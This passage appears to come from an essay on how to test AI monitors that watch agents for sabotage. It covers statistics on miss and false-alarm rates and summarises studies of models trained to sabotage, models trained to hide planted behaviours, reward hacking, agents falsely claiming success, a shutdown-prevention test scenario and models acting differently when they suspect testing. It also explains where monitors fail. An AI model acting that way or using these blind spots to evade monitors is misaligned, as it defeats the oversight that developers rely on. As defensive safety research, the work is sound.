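9. Repeat the tests whenever the monitor's model, its instructions or the agents it watches change, since old results may no longer hold.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a monitor catches every piece of sabotage in a test. It may just have been lucky. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

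$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula covers only perfect scores. Two misses in 100 cases, for example, give an upper limit of about 6%.

In January 2026 Anthropic ran a test that falls at the top of this table. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, checked whether the company's audits of new models would notice one that was working against it. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. Petri, an automated auditing agent, tested all five and generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were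 which then had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly.

Coin tosses would get all five models right only one time in 32, so the audit almost certainly detected a real difference between the saboteurs and the other models. But with no misses in three and no false alarms in two, the upper limits are 63% for the miss rate and 78% for the false positive rate. Those limits understate the evidence a little because they ignore the auditor's confidence, which was above 97% for every saboteur, but five models are too few for any analysis to give a precise error rate. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, as Treutlein and colleagues stress, so even a much larger test of this kind would measure only how well the audit catches saboteurs that don't hide.

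Breaking results down by type requires many more cases. A company that sees no misses in 300 sabotage transcripts can put the overall miss rate below about 1%, at least for that mix of sabotage. If the transcripts are split equally among ten types, each type has only 30, and the company can only put the miss rate for each type below about 10%.

Comparing the monitor with the reviewer also takes more cases than people might expect. Suppose both judge the same 100 sabotage transcripts, and she catches 60 while the monitor catches 70. If both catch 50 of the same transcripts, she alone catches 10 and the monitor alone catches 20. Only those 30 transcripts help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about one time in ten, so the company should test more cases before it concludes that the monitor is better.

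### One bad transcript in 10,000

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, and the monitor catches 90% of it with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million transcripts, 100 contain sabotage and the monitor flags 90 of those. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
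|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching all 100 acts of sabotage instead of 90 would raise the share of flagged transcripts that contain sabotage only from 8% to 9%, so reducing false alarms would help reviewers far more than improving detection. Even 8% is useful, though, because sabotage is about 800 times as common among flagged transcripts as in all traffic. A reviewer who reads 50 flagged transcripts will find about four real cases.

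Measuring a false positive rate this low takes many harmless transcripts, which the company can get from ordinary traffic. Even a perfect score on 300 harmless transcripts would leave open a rate of 1%, at which fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags, which here is 0.11%. The company can therefore put most of its effort into testing the monitor on planted sabotage, since ordinary traffic is of little use for measuring misses.

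A company testing a copied monitor has to decide what counts as a false alarm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to refuse. Those flags are mistakes if the company cares only about harm done, but not if it also wants to know who is making harmful requests.

Guessing the error rates is risky. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) had planned around an AI judge that would detect 90% of agents' failures with 2% false alarms. When Dubey tested a real judge, a Gemini model, on 161 prompts, it detected 55% with 5% false alarms. If sabotage occurred in one transcript in 10,000, only about one in 950 flags from a monitor with those rates would be correct.

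### Training on known misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a black-box study of AI monitors. It used 1,505 pairs of AI responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehavior. When 22 models judged the responses, their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

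How well monitors detected misbehaviour depended heavily on its kind. They were best at catching explicit violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request, and often missed responses in which a misleading hint had steered the model to a wrong answer. Their performance on specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be checked instead of doing the work, fell in between. Monitors prompted to quote evidence for their verdicts missed fewer explicit violations but raised far more false alarms.

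The labels for specification gaming are themselves expert opinion. A response counted only if two reviewers agreed that it was gaming the task, so the test probably also omits any trick that reviewers tend to overlook.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on known misbehaviour helps a monitor catch other kinds. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on explicit violations in code. Its miss rate on new examples of such violations fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

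A larger model might generalise better, but this result should still worry anyone who trains a monitor on an expert's labels. Her labels cover the kinds of misbehaviour she already recognises. Training on them could make the monitor worse at catching every other kind, and it could still get a perfect score on a test built from the kinds she labelled. The company can check for this by leaving one kind of sabotage out of the training data, then testing both the monitor and the model it started from on that kind.

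### Easy and hard targets

Researchers have also planted problems in whole models and sent AI agents to find them. In 2025 Anthropic tested an investigator agent on the model whose hidden objective three of four human teams had uncovered. The agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. A second agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third found seven of ten planted behaviours, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

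Unlike a person, an agent can play such a game many times, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran it on a much larger scale. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

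The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. These detection rates have no matching false positive rate, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten without penalty.

For anyone designing a test, the most useful result is how much the auditor's success depended on the way the behaviours were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of preventing confession. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded on the same behaviours 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination and 22.2% with the hardest. A company that used only the easiest combination would therefore have measured a success rate more than twice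 as high as if it had used only the hardest, and nobody knows which combination produces a model closer to a real misaligned one.

AuditBench also suggests that paired runs should include helpful as well as irrelevant context. Agents that read summaries of earlier tests by Petri asked the target about a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries. But they found the animal welfare behaviour, in which a model withholds information from users who might harm animals, in only 37 runs, down from 60. Overall, their success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, even though the summaries were relevant and partly correct, possibly because good leads kept the agents from looking for other behaviours.

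### Repeat runs and second opinions

A monitor that gives the same verdict ten times shows little random error, but the verdict may still be wrong. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). It took real coding sessions and had a model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. Sixteen models then scored the resulting 2,904 transcripts for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe).

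Averaging repeated scores from one model helped small models a little and large ones hardly at all. Averaging different models' scores worked better, and two cheap models often did better than one expensive one. Averaging repeated scores cancels only noise and leaves the model's consistent errors, which a second model may not share.

The best combinations all mixed models from different companies. Claude models tended to misjudge the same transcripts in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of up to 0.78, and the errors of two GPT models had a correlation of 0.76. If a company builds its monitor on one Claude model and checks it with another, the second model is therefore a less independent check than the company may think.

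The scores also depended heavily on which model gave them. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. Apollo Research thought this deserved a 7 or 8. GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, Opus 4.8 a 5 and Sonnet 4.6 a 2. If the company sends every transcript scored 7 or higher to human reviewers, the choice of model could decide whether anyone reads this one. The company needs to set a separate threshold for each model.

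Apollo Research had no independent ground truth for severity. Its reference scores came from several AI models, which were told what had been inserted and checked the scores in stages. Apollo adjusted this process until the results matched staff members' views in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. This is close agreement, but it doesn't establish that the scores are correct. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other (0.93) more than any model agreed with the reference (0.90 at best), and we can't tell from those figures whether the two models share a bias or the reference has one. The judges were also told which type of failure to look for, which a monitor on live traffic usually isn't.

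### Does the monitor find the real fault?

A monitor can flag a transcript that contains planted sabotage but cite something harmless as the reason. A human reviewer who reads that explanation may find the complaint baseless and dismiss the flag. Testers should therefore record whether the monitor identified the sabotage, as well as whether it raised an alarm.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a solution was flawed and, if so, locate the flaw. It used correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong with the flawed ones. On a set of hard science questions, several models were about equally good at telling whether solutions were flawed, but GPT-4o was much worse than the others at locating the flaws.

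The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these cases, and the human programmers did so in 26%. Recchia and colleagues point out that the programmers also disagreed a lot with one another, so some of these cases may have no single right answer. Another AI model checked whether each explanation matched the expert's, which adds some error to these figures.

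FindTheFlaws is also a good example of testing experts and models on the same cases. On medical questions chosen for their difficulty, a single clinician correctly described 34% of the errors and the best model 80%. Training that model to copy the clinician might well have made it worse. The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer key came from several clinicians and any one person would sometimes disagree with it. On a separate set of surgery questions, the majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. A company can't know whether its own reviewer resembles the single clinician or the panel of three until it tests her.

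### The whole pipeline, and the next model

Anthropic's audit of the five models is a good argument for testing the whole pipeline. On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage. Two of the models had even written down their intention to do harm. But the overall report left the sabotage out, and the average scores hid it because all five models misbehaved in minor ways across many transcripts. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

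The automated agent would have scored well on a test that counted only flagged transcripts and poorly on one that counted only final reports. For a monitor, the equivalent mistake would be to judge each agent by its average suspicion score, which would barely move if the agent committed one act of sabotage in 1,000 sessions.

Planting cases in live traffic tests all of these stages at once, including the people. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted transcripts so they can call off a false emergency. Reviewers who know that tests are common may become more alert, which would make the pipeline look slightly better than it is.

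Dubey's study shows why the tests need repeating. It used statistical monitors, which learn what an agent's normal runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. Dubey calibrated one on agents built on a Qwen model, then used it on agents built on a Llama model, with the same tasks and tools. It then did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on the Llama agents, it worked well again. Monitors built on language models may be less fragile, but a company that retests only when it upgrades the monitor would miss this kind of failure.

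### Planted sabotage and the real thing

These tests depend on planted failures resembling real ones, and they may not. An engineer who writes sabotage transcripts will write the sabotage that engineers think of. If the same security reviewer writes both the monitor's checklist and the test cases, the monitor will score very well even if it misses failures she didn't think of.

Dubey tested monitors on failures planted in agents' runs and on failures that happened naturally. The monitors did well on many of the planted failures but no better than chance on the natural ones, where they ranked some healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones. There were only a handful of natural failures, and in seven of them the agent had stopped without finishing, which a trivial program could detect. This direct evidence is too limited to estimate how much planted tests exaggerate monitors' performance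 in general, but it fits what critics of those tests would predict.

One response is to test the monitor on failures that occur naturally, in tasks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected thousands of runs in which agents worked in simulated environments, and checked the state of each environment to see whether the agents had done what they said. Agents often claimed success when they had failed. AI judges were poor at noticing this, and for the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge. No tester had to invent these failures, but as far as anyone knows they were mostly honest mistakes or carelessness, and a monitor that catches those may still miss an agent that is trying to deceive it.

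Testers can also check whether planted faults leave superficial traces, since a monitor might pass the test by learning those traces. *CatchBench* (2026) inserts known faults into records of real runs, because too few labelled real faults exist, and tests whether a simple detector can spot the insertions by such traces. A company could do the same with its sabotage transcripts before using them. *CatchBench* also calls for people to confirm that the planted faults look like real ones, but reports that this hasn't yet been done.

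Making the surroundings realistic is easier than making the sabotage realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test as the real one half the time. It did so 4.6% of the time when Petri had to make everything up, and 32.8% when Petri could use real instructions, tools and code. Anthropic has since released an add-on for Petri that runs tests inside the software a model would actually use.

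That improvement didn't carry over to dramatic scenarios. In a test where a model could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials left the figure near zero, and rewriting the scenario as well raised it to only 19.3%. Part of the problem may be that real emergencies also look fake, since the judge tended to mistake real conversations about harmful things for tests. So for the most serious kinds of sabotage, a company may never be able to write a test that an agent mistakes for a real situation.

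The more realistic tests didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its coding tasks. This is mildly reassuring about older results, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions might change its behaviour only when it was nearly certain nobody was testing it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations with a new model in place of the old one, which gave informative estimates of how often the new model would misbehave after release. But OpenAI also recommends purpose-built tests for rare and severe risks such as sabotage, because ordinary traffic may not include any examples. The sensible compromise for testing a monitor is to insert sabotage into real sessions, as Apollo Research did, so that everything else in the session is genuine.

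I think the objection is much stronger against good results than against bad ones. A monitor that catches 95% of planted sabotage may still miss most real sabotage, because a real saboteur may be subtler than the testers. But if it catches 40% of sabotage that engineers made up in an afternoon, there is no reason to expect it to do better against an agent that is trying to avoid detection.

### What testing costs

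Running the monitor is cheap. If the company prepares 300 sabotage transcripts and 300 harmless ones, and runs the monitor on each three times with an irrelevant note and three times without, it will get 3,600 verdicts. At the prices Apollo Research reports, these would cost about $1,500 with Opus 4.8 and about $150 with Gemini 3 Flash.

People's time costs far more. If the security reviewer needs 20 minutes per transcript, judging all 600 would take her 200 hours, or five working weeks. Judging a random 100 would take her less than a working week. Someone else has to invent and write 300 different acts of sabotage.

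I think a company can often skip these tests if it uses the monitor as one of several signals for choosing which transcripts people read. If one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, a team that reads 50 random transcripts a week will come across a case about once every four years. If the team instead reads 50 flagged transcripts a week and only 1% of the flags are correct, it will find a case about every two weeks. Even a poor monitor can therefore beat random reading, and the team will soon find out if the flags are worthless, because it reads the flagged transcripts.

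Nobody reads the transcripts that the monitor passes, so the company doesn't learn in the same way whether those passes were correct. It therefore needs known-answer tests before it treats a pass as evidence of safety, for example by reducing human review, giving agents access to more systems, or telling a regulator that its agents behave well.

Adding more untested signals doesn't solve this problem, because they may all share a blind spot. A few dozen planted transcripts would give the company a good idea of whether they do. Thirty are too few to prove that a monitor's miss rate is low, but if the monitor misses 15 of them, the company will learn within a few days that its passes mean very little.
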